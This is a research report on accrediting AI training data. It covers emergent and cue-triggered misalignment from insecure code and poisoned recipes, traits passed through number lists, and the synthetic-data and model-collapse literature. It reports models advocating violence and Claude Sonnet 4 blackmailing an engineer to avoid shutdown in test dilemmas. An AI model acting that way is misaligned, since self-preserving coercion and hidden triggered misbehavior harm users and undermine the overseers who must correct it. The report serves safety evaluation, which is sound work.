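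Fixing the seed would make the result more repeatable, but it wouldn't guarantee that the chosen model is good. The developer would still have to test that model, and the approval would depend on the seed and the training settings as well as the photographs. For the chat assistant, 100 full training runs would be far too expensive, so the developer would have to rely mainly on tests of the one model it trained.

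## Can data that pass inspection still produce unwanted behavior?

Yes, they can. Language models trained on examples that looked harmless, or flawed in only one narrow way, have praised Nazis, recommended violence or picked up another model's preferences. The choice of data still matters a great deal, and some choices have made models measurably safer, but researchers learned which ones worked by training models and testing them. An accreditor could do the same, although the results for one model can be a poor guide to another.

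### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on conversations in which users ask for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws. The users hadn't requested flawed code, and the assistant gave no warning. The fine-tuned model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

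The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20 percent misaligned answers came from eight questions that the original researchers picked after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One dataset answered the same requests with secure code. The other contained the same insecure code as the original dataset, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

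An inspector reading the original dataset item by item could have found the security flaws, so a rule that all code must be secure would have kept it out, but a search for violence, hatred or weapon recipes would have found nothing. A program that scanned only the code would have given the original dataset and the teaching version the same score, even though they led to different models. The datasets differed in what the users had asked for. Betley's team suggested that the teaching version was harmless because a reader can explain the assistant's answers without assuming bad intentions.

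Later work found that the teaching version could also produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on it with seven different random seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added wording like that of the training data, mentioning a class and saying that the request was for legitimate purposes, an average of 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the added wording. For GPT-4o trained on the same teaching data, only 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned with the added wording.

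### Misbehavior that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, and they produced it in several other ways. In one experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

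Any competent inspector would have found the poisonous recipes, but insecure code is easier to overlook in a large mixed dataset, so the result matters more there. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate was 22.3 percent when an instruction told the model to format its answers as Python code. Further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations reduced the problem but did not quite remove it.

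An inspector could also reject data that help. Earlier researchers had added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example. An inspector might delete that instruction, but it made the trained models less misaligned on ordinary questions, perhaps because it explained the bad code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, such as telling the model to be truth-seeking, could bring the misbehavior back.

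### How often insecure code has this effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 models that anyone can download. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then asked each version to complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

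The effect recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed. Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally did worse. But size isn't a complete explanation, because the original study found some of its strongest effects in a coding model with 32 billion parameters, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

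The subject of the data mattered too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all of them became more misaligned. This is less surprising than the result for code, because the test included questions about people's safety, which is close to what the models had learned from the bad advice.

Training settings also made a large difference. Misalignment usually appeared late, after a model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs where code caused misalignment, stopping early prevented it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein also cut GPT-4o's learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) to 3 percent of its default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and almost none of the skill. The same dataset could therefore produce an acceptable or an unacceptable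 model depending on when a developer stopped training.

Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested. Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, while others point to the intentions that the data imply or to the training process. Until researchers settle this, an accreditor has no principled way to set a limit such as a maximum share of insecure code.

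### Traits hidden in numbers

Insecure code at least has a visible fault. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love, say, wolves.
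2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", normally another copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent before training to 50.4 percent afterward. An inspector who read all 10,000 training examples would have seen only lists of numbers.

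Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why it helps if the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The main idea fits in a few lines. Suppose that training the teacher on the trait shifts its parameters by a small step d. On any given input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J d, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student then takes one training step to bring its own outputs on that input closer to the teacher's. If squared error measures the gap between them, the student's parameters move by

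student's step = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the directions of the two steps, multiply them parameter by parameter and add up the results:

d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η |J d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The step d strengthened the trait in the teacher, so a step in a similar direction will tend to strengthen it in the student. The inequality holds for any J, so the input can be about anything. The proof fails if the student starts from different parameters, because the gap between the two models' outputs then also includes all their other differences.

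The theorem covers one small training step in which the student directly imitates the teacher's outputs, whereas the experiments use many steps on filtered text. The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect. It shows that a shared starting point is enough under its assumptions, but not that it is necessary.

Tang and colleagues tested whether it is necessary, using small Pythia and OLMo language models. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Chance alone would rarely make more than about 4 percent of students count as affected.

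| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in the animal's probability, among affected students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

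The effect can cross between models, but it is usually much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. A student built on a different base model gained almost nothing from the same kind of training, scoring 9.5 percent compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

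*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it generated the numbers, the trait barely transferred. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

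Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Most of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also weakened when the student's instructions during testing differed from those during training. In the wolf experiment, removing the standard opening instruction lowered the figure from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million. The effect exists but is easily disrupted, and it may be rare in ordinary fine-tuning.

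Inspectors could do somewhat better by examining the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. A program could therefore sometimes detect that the numbers were unusual for that model, but not that they would make another model fond of wolves. Scrambling the data may also help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

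Examining the student model is more informative than examining the data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its trained parameters alone. An inspector who has only the data may benefit most from knowing which model produced the numbers.

### Harmless facts that add up

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of facts can also change how it behaves in general, a problem that Betley and colleagues described in December 2025 and called weird generalization. For example, Nief and colleagues mention that models trained on old-fashioned bird names sometimes adopted the persona of someone from the period when those names were used.

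A more worrying dataset, which Dubiński and colleagues reused, contained 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. Asked for a favorite composer, the assistant named Wagner. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally behaved well and called itself ChatGPT. When Dubiński and colleagues asked it to give its name in the unusual format, it answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. In that format it also gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of the standard questions.

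A random sample of 300 examples would contain about nine of the biographical ones. Inspectors would have no reason to object to them, because liking Wagner is harmless. As with the scratched lens in the vehicle dataset, the fault is in the collection as a whole rather than in any one item. Someone who sorted the examples by format would find all 90 biographical ones together and might well guess whom they described. But this works only if the examples share a feature that a program can sort by and someone decides to look.

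### Where choosing data works

The contents of a dataset still matter. *Deep Ignorance* provides strong evidence that removing text can remove a capability. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text related to dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text did not fully restore their performance on those questions. Fine-tuning on less than a tenth as much text defeated safeguards added after pretraining.

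The filtered models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for example through a search tool. Removing everything about nerve agents from the chat assistant's training data would support the claim that the assistant hasn't learned the recipe, but would give less support to the claim that it won't explain a recipe it finds online. Filtering probably works better on knowledge than on attitudes, because a model can rarely state a detailed fact that it can't work out and that wasn't in its training data, whereas it can apparently pick up an attitude from code or lists of numbers.

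Training text can also influence which actions a model chooses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of the same size that differed in their training text about AI. For two of them, they added AI-written documents in which AI systems behave badly or well, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. Some scenarios had been used to write the added documents, and others came from textbooks that had not.

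| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios behind the added documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement from the documents about well-behaved AI was large and carried over to scenarios they did not cover. It also persisted after all four models went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on those documents then chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

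An inspector would have had trouble predicting these results. Many of the helpful documents describe an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it, so a filter for text about AI deception might have removed them. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model worse at first, but after the further training it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each variant only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all four variants showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, so the better text did not prevent it.

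*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the most direct comparison of datasets that would pass the same inspection. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from taking drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22 percent of tests. After they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, keeping only examples in which the assistant behaved properly, the rate fell only to 15 percent.

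Kutasov and colleagues then produced new answers to similar dilemmas, and in these answers the assistant also reasoned about its ethical obligations. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and training on a larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1 percent. An inspector who checked only whether the assistant had done the right thing would have passed all of these datasets.

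But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, needed only 3 million tokens to match the test result that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also improved the results of a broader audit. Quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

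Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful actions on its own. Their results give accreditors reason to be careful about tests as well as data, because a dataset that resembles the approval test can improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere. Accreditors should therefore keep some tests secret and make them quite different from the training examples.

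### Accreditation by trial training

Accreditors could fine-tune a reference model on the dataset, test it, and approve the data only if the model behaved acceptably, so they wouldn't have to rely on reading the data. This test would have flagged the original insecure-code dataset if the reference model had been GPT-4o. It would also have distinguished between Anthropic's datasets, which looked alike to anyone checking only the assistant's actions. It could have revealed the preference for wolves too, if the reference model and the teacher shared a base model and the tests included questions about animals.

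Fine-tuning trials take fairly little computing. Schreiber and Goldstein used only 5,400 examples of code per model. Pretraining takes much more. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and those models are small by current standards. An accreditor could therefore realistically test the chat assistant's pretraining text only on a model much smaller than the assistant.

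The trial should include a control, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's behavior. Domingues and colleagues provide a good example. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and, as a control for 12 of them, also trained on the same prompts with good answers. They scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could differ greatly in which kinds they showed, so a dataset could pass on its average score and still make the model much more deceptive.

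The testers also need to try cues taken from the data. If they had asked only standard questions, they would have missed the fish recipes, the Hitler answers and the effect of the teaching data on GPT-4.1. Even if inspectors find no fault in the dataset, they can list its topics, formats and recurring phrases for testers to add to ordinary questions. Testers can't try every combination, but they would at least be using the kinds of prompts that have revealed problems to researchers before.

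A harder problem is that the developer may use a different base model from the accreditor's. If an accreditor had tested the insecure code on three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models, chosen at random, there is a 55 percent chance that it would have missed both of the consistently affected models. Testing the largest models would have worked in this case, but an accreditor would be inclined to use small ones to save money, and those mostly showed no effect. A subliminal trait could likewise go unnoticed in the trial and then appear in a developer's model that shared a base with the teacher.

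Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) give another reason to expect such differences. They used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning, which nobody can learn from the dataset.

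Using the developer's own base model and training settings would remove much of this uncertainty, but it would also make the trial almost the same as testing the finished model. A separate trial would still be worthwhile for a fine-tuning dataset that the developer plans to combine with others, because comparison with a control could show which dataset was causing unwanted behavior. The combination also needs its own test, since mixing ordinary conversations into training data that contains insecure code can make the code's effects harder to detect with standard questions.

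An approval based on a trial should therefore name the base model, the training settings and the tests. If the chat assistant's developer moved to a new base model, someone would have to repeat the trial, much as the F-35 simulator needs a new accreditation when the aircraft's software changes.

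## How would synthetic data be accredited?

Synthetic data are training data produced by a simulator or an AI model rather than recorded from the world. Officials could accredit simulated images much as they accredit simulations now, but the stated use would have to be training a model, because approval for testing doesn't cover training. Text and images from an AI model are harder to accredit, since there is often nothing specific in the world to compare them with. In both cases, the best evidence comes from training models on the data and testing those models on real examples.

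### Why approval for testing doesn't cover training

Suppose DoD accredits an image simulator for testing the vehicle classifier. The evidence might be that a classifier trained on real photographs makes about the same mistakes on simulated scenes as on photographs of the same places. If the developer then wants to use the simulator to make training images, that is a new intended use, and the earlier evidence does little to support it.

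A simulator might draw the shadows of armored vehicles slightly too sharp, and it would repeat that flaw in every image. A classifier trained on real photographs might still do well when tested on these images, because it never learned to rely on that sharpness. But a classifier trained on them could learn to recognize armored vehicles by their sharp shadows, and would then fail on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defense researchers, suggests that models may learn such artifacts and that a few real images may help correct this.

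A simulator can also be good for training but bad for testing. In domain randomization, developers vary lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that real images look like one more variation. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which adding variation helped more than adding realism. Training on buses with checkerboard paint might teach a classifier to ignore paint, but its score on those buses would be a poor measure of its accuracy on real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a mismatch with reality can change the result of an individual test.

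The accreditor would therefore need a new statement of intended use, such as "Produce 50,000 labeled images of all four vehicle types, to be combined with 200,000 real photographs, for training a classifier of this design." The main criterion would be accuracy on real photographs, compared with the same classifier trained without the simulated images. The statement specifies all four vehicle types because if the developer simulated only armored vehicles, perhaps because real photographs of them were scarce, a classifier could learn that anything that looks computer-generated is an armored vehicle.

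### How models trained on simulated images do on real ones

The closest published case to the vehicle classifier is *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on 449 real photographs from the web. Some versions used 150 images per type rendered from 3D models of the vehicles, and others used 150 per type from an AI image generator. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the detector finds and names vehicles on a scale from 0 to 100.

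| Training images | With 8 real photographs per type | With 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Training on the 2,250 simulated images alone gave a score of 26.6, compared with 62.9 for training on 120 real photographs. Adding the simulated images to those 120 photographs raised the score by about 15 points, but adding them to 360 photographs raised it by only about 5. A certificate stating that the images improve accuracy by 15 points would therefore mislead a developer who already had many real photographs. Most of the pictures were also close-ups, so the figures may not hold for aerial views.

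The benefit also depends on the model. Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images, then added 2,100 simulated ones. They concluded that a moderate amount of simulated data helps, but only five of the 13 detectors improved and seven got worse. Their best detector rose from 0.733 to 0.758 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another fell from 0.736 to 0.692. With 4,200 simulated images, 12 of the 13 did worse than with real images alone. The comparison is imperfect because they trained the real-only versions on a different computer, possibly with different settings. Still, the results are a good reason not to extend an approval from one model design to another.

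Simulated datasets also differ greatly from one another. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares detectors trained on four simulated driving datasets and tested on the same real street scenes. Their scores ranged from 9.9 to 48.6 out of 100, with the highest going to the paper's own dataset. According to *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026), accurate geometry is not enough. A detector trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.799 for how closely its boxes matched real vehicles, while one trained on images from a geometrically realistic driving simulator scored 0.538. Further training that included 500 real images raised the latter score to 0.888. Nobody trained a version on those 500 images without the simulated ones, so the simulated images may have contributed nothing.

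Testing a model only on images from the simulator that produced its training data would hide any drop in performance on real images. In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026), a detector trained only on synthetic images found 98.5 percent of the objects in synthetic test images but 75.5 percent in real ones.

### What would AI-written data be compared with?

Validation compares data with a referent, and whether AI-written data have one depends on the task. An inspector can check the answer to a mathematics problem, or compare a rewritten web page with the original. But if a model writes examples of how the chat assistant should respond to someone in distress, recorded conversations are a poor referent, because the developer wants the assistant to do better than people usually do. The inspector would have to ask experts whether the advice is good, or compare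 the examples with a written statement of the desired behavior, which is closer to verification than validation.

Developers already use large amounts of synthetic data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard component of language model training. They cite one dataset for which developers rewrote two trillion tokens of web text, and several recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Their own dataset, which Hugging Face released, has 486 billion tokens. These totals don't show what share of a leading model's training text is synthetic.

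### What should the accreditor approve?

An official could approve the output, the model that generated it, the prompts and filters, or all of these. Niklaus and colleagues provide the best evidence on which parts matter. They had models rewrite web pages, then trained new 1.2-billion-parameter models on an equal mix of rewritten and original text. When only the prompt changed, and the generating model and source pages stayed the same, average test scores ranged from 11.8 for textbook-like passages of facts to 15.3 for mathematics problems. A model trained on the best ordinary web text scored 13.8.

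The size of the generating model mattered less. Going from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the score from 13.8 to 15.3, but using a 27-billion-parameter model gave only 14.8. The original text in the mix also substantially affected the score. An accreditor who approved a generating model for its size or reputation would therefore have only weak evidence about the data it produces.

The filtering of synthetic data also matters. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes the effect of using a verifier to discard bad synthetic examples before training. Whether this helps depends partly on how selective and how biased the verifier is. A verifier that rejected correct but unusual answers would make the data narrower while appearing to clean them.

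The AI-generated vehicle pictures show how many steps can need checking. Fokkinga and colleagues used one model to caption the real photographs, fine-tuned an image generator separately for each vehicle type, used a language model to write new prompts, and used another model to draw a box around each vehicle. They labeled each picture according to which generator had made it, without anyone identifying the vehicle. The pictures often didn't match the requested viewpoint. Prompts for a three-quarter view of a vehicle partly hidden by boulders tended to produce front views. An inspector who counted viewpoints in the prompts would therefore overestimate the range of viewpoints in the pictures.

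It seems best to accredit a fixed version of the synthetic dataset and treat the record of the pipeline that generated it as supporting evidence. Running the same pipeline again may produce a different dataset, as repeating ImageNet's collection procedure did. Approving the pipeline itself makes sense mainly when the data don't exist in advance, as in the assistant's reinforcement learning. Inspectors would then have to keep sampling the pipeline's output.

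### A fault that no single item reveals

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives an example of why the pipeline's settings matter. A language model picks each word partly at random, so generating text involves a random seed, as training does. In some widely used software, setting one seed for a batch gives every request in the batch the same random numbers. Each text is still a fair sample of what the model might write, so an inspector reading one text would notice nothing wrong, but the texts share phrases. In the first batches from five models, 6 to 9 percent of texts opened with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3 percent when each request had its own seed.

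Training on such texts can make the problem much worse. Liu and Han had a 1.6-billion-parameter model write continuations of real passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for three rounds. When they used the same seed throughout, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed the batch's seed each round, it ended at 0.95. They also found as much repetition as they expected in data released from a peer-reviewed study's pipeline. Inspectors could detect this repetition with a program that compares texts, and they could use a record of the seeds to know when to look for it.

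### Model collapse, step by step

Even without such a mistake, models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first, and later models may produce only a narrow range of outputs that barely resemble the original data.

A small example shows why. Suppose that one of 1,000 documents is about a rare disease, and that a perfect model learns the share of every subject exactly. The model writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the disease. The chance that none of them is about the disease is

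0.999^1000 ≈ 37 percent

If that happens, a model trained only on the new documents gives the disease a probability of zero, and so does every later model trained the same way. If one new document covers the disease, the next round carries the same risk. If two do, the risk falls to about 14 percent, but it never reaches zero. After ten rounds, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84 percent. A subject that fills 100 of the documents is very unlikely to vanish in any one round, but Shumailov and colleagues show that if the process continues forever, only one kind of output will eventually remain.

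Real models add other errors, because they have limited capacity and training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on text that the previous version had generated, and the model got worse at predicting real text. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

### What changes when real data stay in

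In most early studies, researchers threw away the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers are more likely to add synthetic data to what they already have. In the example, the original document about the disease would then remain. After ten rounds it would be one of 11,000 documents, and on average about ten of the synthetic ones would also be about the disease, so the model could still learn about it.

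They proved a version of this for simple linear models. Let E be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. After n models in sequence, the error is

- n × E if each new dataset replaces the last;
- at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E if the data accumulate.

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. For the tenth model, the error is ten times the original under replacement and at most 1.55 times the original under accumulation. In experiments with small language models and a model of molecules, error also rose under replacement but not under accumulation. For a model that generated faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses tended to disappear. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) later proved that some models can collapse severely even when the data accumulate.

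### The dispute over small synthetic shares

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that even 1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. For a linear model with plenty of data, they derived roughly

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of input features, σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic labels depart from the real relationship. Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows.

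The size of the second term matters more than its existence. Suppose c² equals σ² and there are 100 features. With 1 percent synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001σ², and the first term stays larger until the dataset reaches a million examples. With 10 percent, the first term stays larger only until 10,000 examples. The formula has no threshold, so 1 percent is only an illustration. In experiments with small language models, Dohmatob and colleagues found that synthetic text slowed improvement, and they predicted an eventual plateau.

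This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' because the two teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean that error stops falling as the dataset grows. *Position* (2025) likewise treats whether old data remain and what share of the data is real as separate questions. The two teams' assumptions differ too. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed bias in the synthetic labels, which more data can't average away.

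The formula also shows when synthetic data help. With 1,000 real examples and 100 features, the error is about 0.1σ². Adding 1,000 synthetic examples with a small mismatch (c² = 0.1σ²) lowers it to about 0.075σ². If c² is ten times larger, the error rises to about 0.3σ². Both datasets are half synthetic, so an accreditor who limited only the synthetic share would treat them alike.

Li and Zou (2026) proved in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* that, for linear models, mixing synthetic and real data leaves a permanent error, but training on synthetic data first and real data afterward avoids it. The same files could therefore pass or fail accreditation depending on how a developer used them.

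Researchers still disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), 10 percent real data in each round kept a 125-million-parameter language model from collapsing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from theory that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the usual advice is to keep real human data in the corpus, and cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes models more fragile. The advice is sensible, but none of this research gives accreditors a general minimum share of real data to require.

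### Do quality scores predict how a model will perform?

Software can score a synthetic dataset for fidelity, diversity and coverage without training a model on it. Fidelity is how closely the items resemble real ones, diversity is how much they differ from one another, and coverage is how much of the real range of conditions they include. All three scores can reveal bad data, but none has proved a reliable substitute for training a model on the data and testing that model.

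A single quality score for each set of synthetic pictures couldn't have predicted the results of Fokkinga and colleagues' experiment, because the ranking changed when real photographs were added. Used alone, the more photorealistic AI-generated pictures beat the simulated ones, scoring 48.8 or more against 26.6. But the simulated pictures helped more when combined with real photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues think this is because the simulation's 3D models covered more shapes and viewpoints. The image generators had also learned from the same real photographs, so their pictures probably added less new information.

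High diversity can be a bad sign, because incoherent text is also very diverse. In Liu and Han's experiments, three of eight models became incoherent while their share of unique four-word sequences stayed high. The problem did show up in a second measure, how predictable the text was to another language model. Moderate diversity does seem useful, as Niklaus and colleagues found that varied output mattered more than consistent formatting. Inspectors should measure diversity across the whole dataset, because *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how models repeat themselves from one batch to the next.

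Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that broadening the coverage of synthetic data gives no assurance of robustness, which is also true of collected data.

Small training trials look more promising. Niklaus and colleagues repeated their comparison of generating models using trained models of four sizes, from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. At every size, the smallest generating model did worst, and going above 1 billion parameters in the generating model brought little or no improvement. An accreditor could therefore learn something about a pipeline, at least its effect on average performance, by training models much smaller than the developer's.

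### What a certificate would have to record

A certificate for synthetic data would need everything that one for collected data needs, plus several entries about how the developer produced the data.

| Extra entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The simulator or generating model, with its exact version | An update introduces new flaws under the old approval |
| The real data behind the generator | Test photographs have already shaped the training images |
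| Prompts or scene settings, and the method of labeling | Inspectors mistake what the developer requested for what the data contain |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | A whole batch shares the same phrases |
| Filters, and the share of items they removed | A biased filter has discarded rare but valid examples |
| Rounds of generation since the last real data | Rare content disappears gradually |
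| The real data to combine with it, and the order of training | Data that help in one mixture do harm in another |
| The base model of the generator | A model built on the same base picks up hidden traits |

China's draft standard already covers the generating model's version, but most of the other entries go beyond it. Developers would have to keep these records while they generate the data, because inspectors may not be able to recover them later. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect synthetic text in training data, reports mixed results from small tests.

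That difficulty also affects datasets that nobody intended to be synthetic. Web pages increasingly contain AI-written text, usually without a label. A certificate for the chat assistant's pretraining text could record where and when the developer collected each page, but in most cases it could not record whether a person wrote it.

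## How would anyone know that a model was trained on the accredited data?

At present, outsiders would mostly have to trust the developer. A certificate for a dataset supports a claim about a model only if the developer trained the model on that version of the dataset and on nothing else that would affect the claim. An auditor with full access to the training records can detect large departures from the declared data, but not small ones. Cryptographic proofs would provide stronger evidence, but they are still far too slow for training a large language model from scratch. The chat assistant also produces its own examples in its last stage of training, so officials have no finished dataset to accredit beforehand.

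### Fixing the version with a hash

An accreditor can specify which version of a dataset it accredited by publishing the dataset's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint like those in SIEVE's certificates. For a well-designed hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If someone corrects a single label in the vehicle dataset, its hash no longer matches the certificate.

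One hash for the whole dataset shows only that something changed, so a hash tree is more useful. To build one, the developer hashes each photograph with its label, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. For 300,000 photographs this takes 19 rounds. The developer can then prove that a photograph belongs to the accredited version by supplying 19 hashes, without revealing the other photographs. Inspectors can also compare the lists of individual hashes from two versions to find which items differ.

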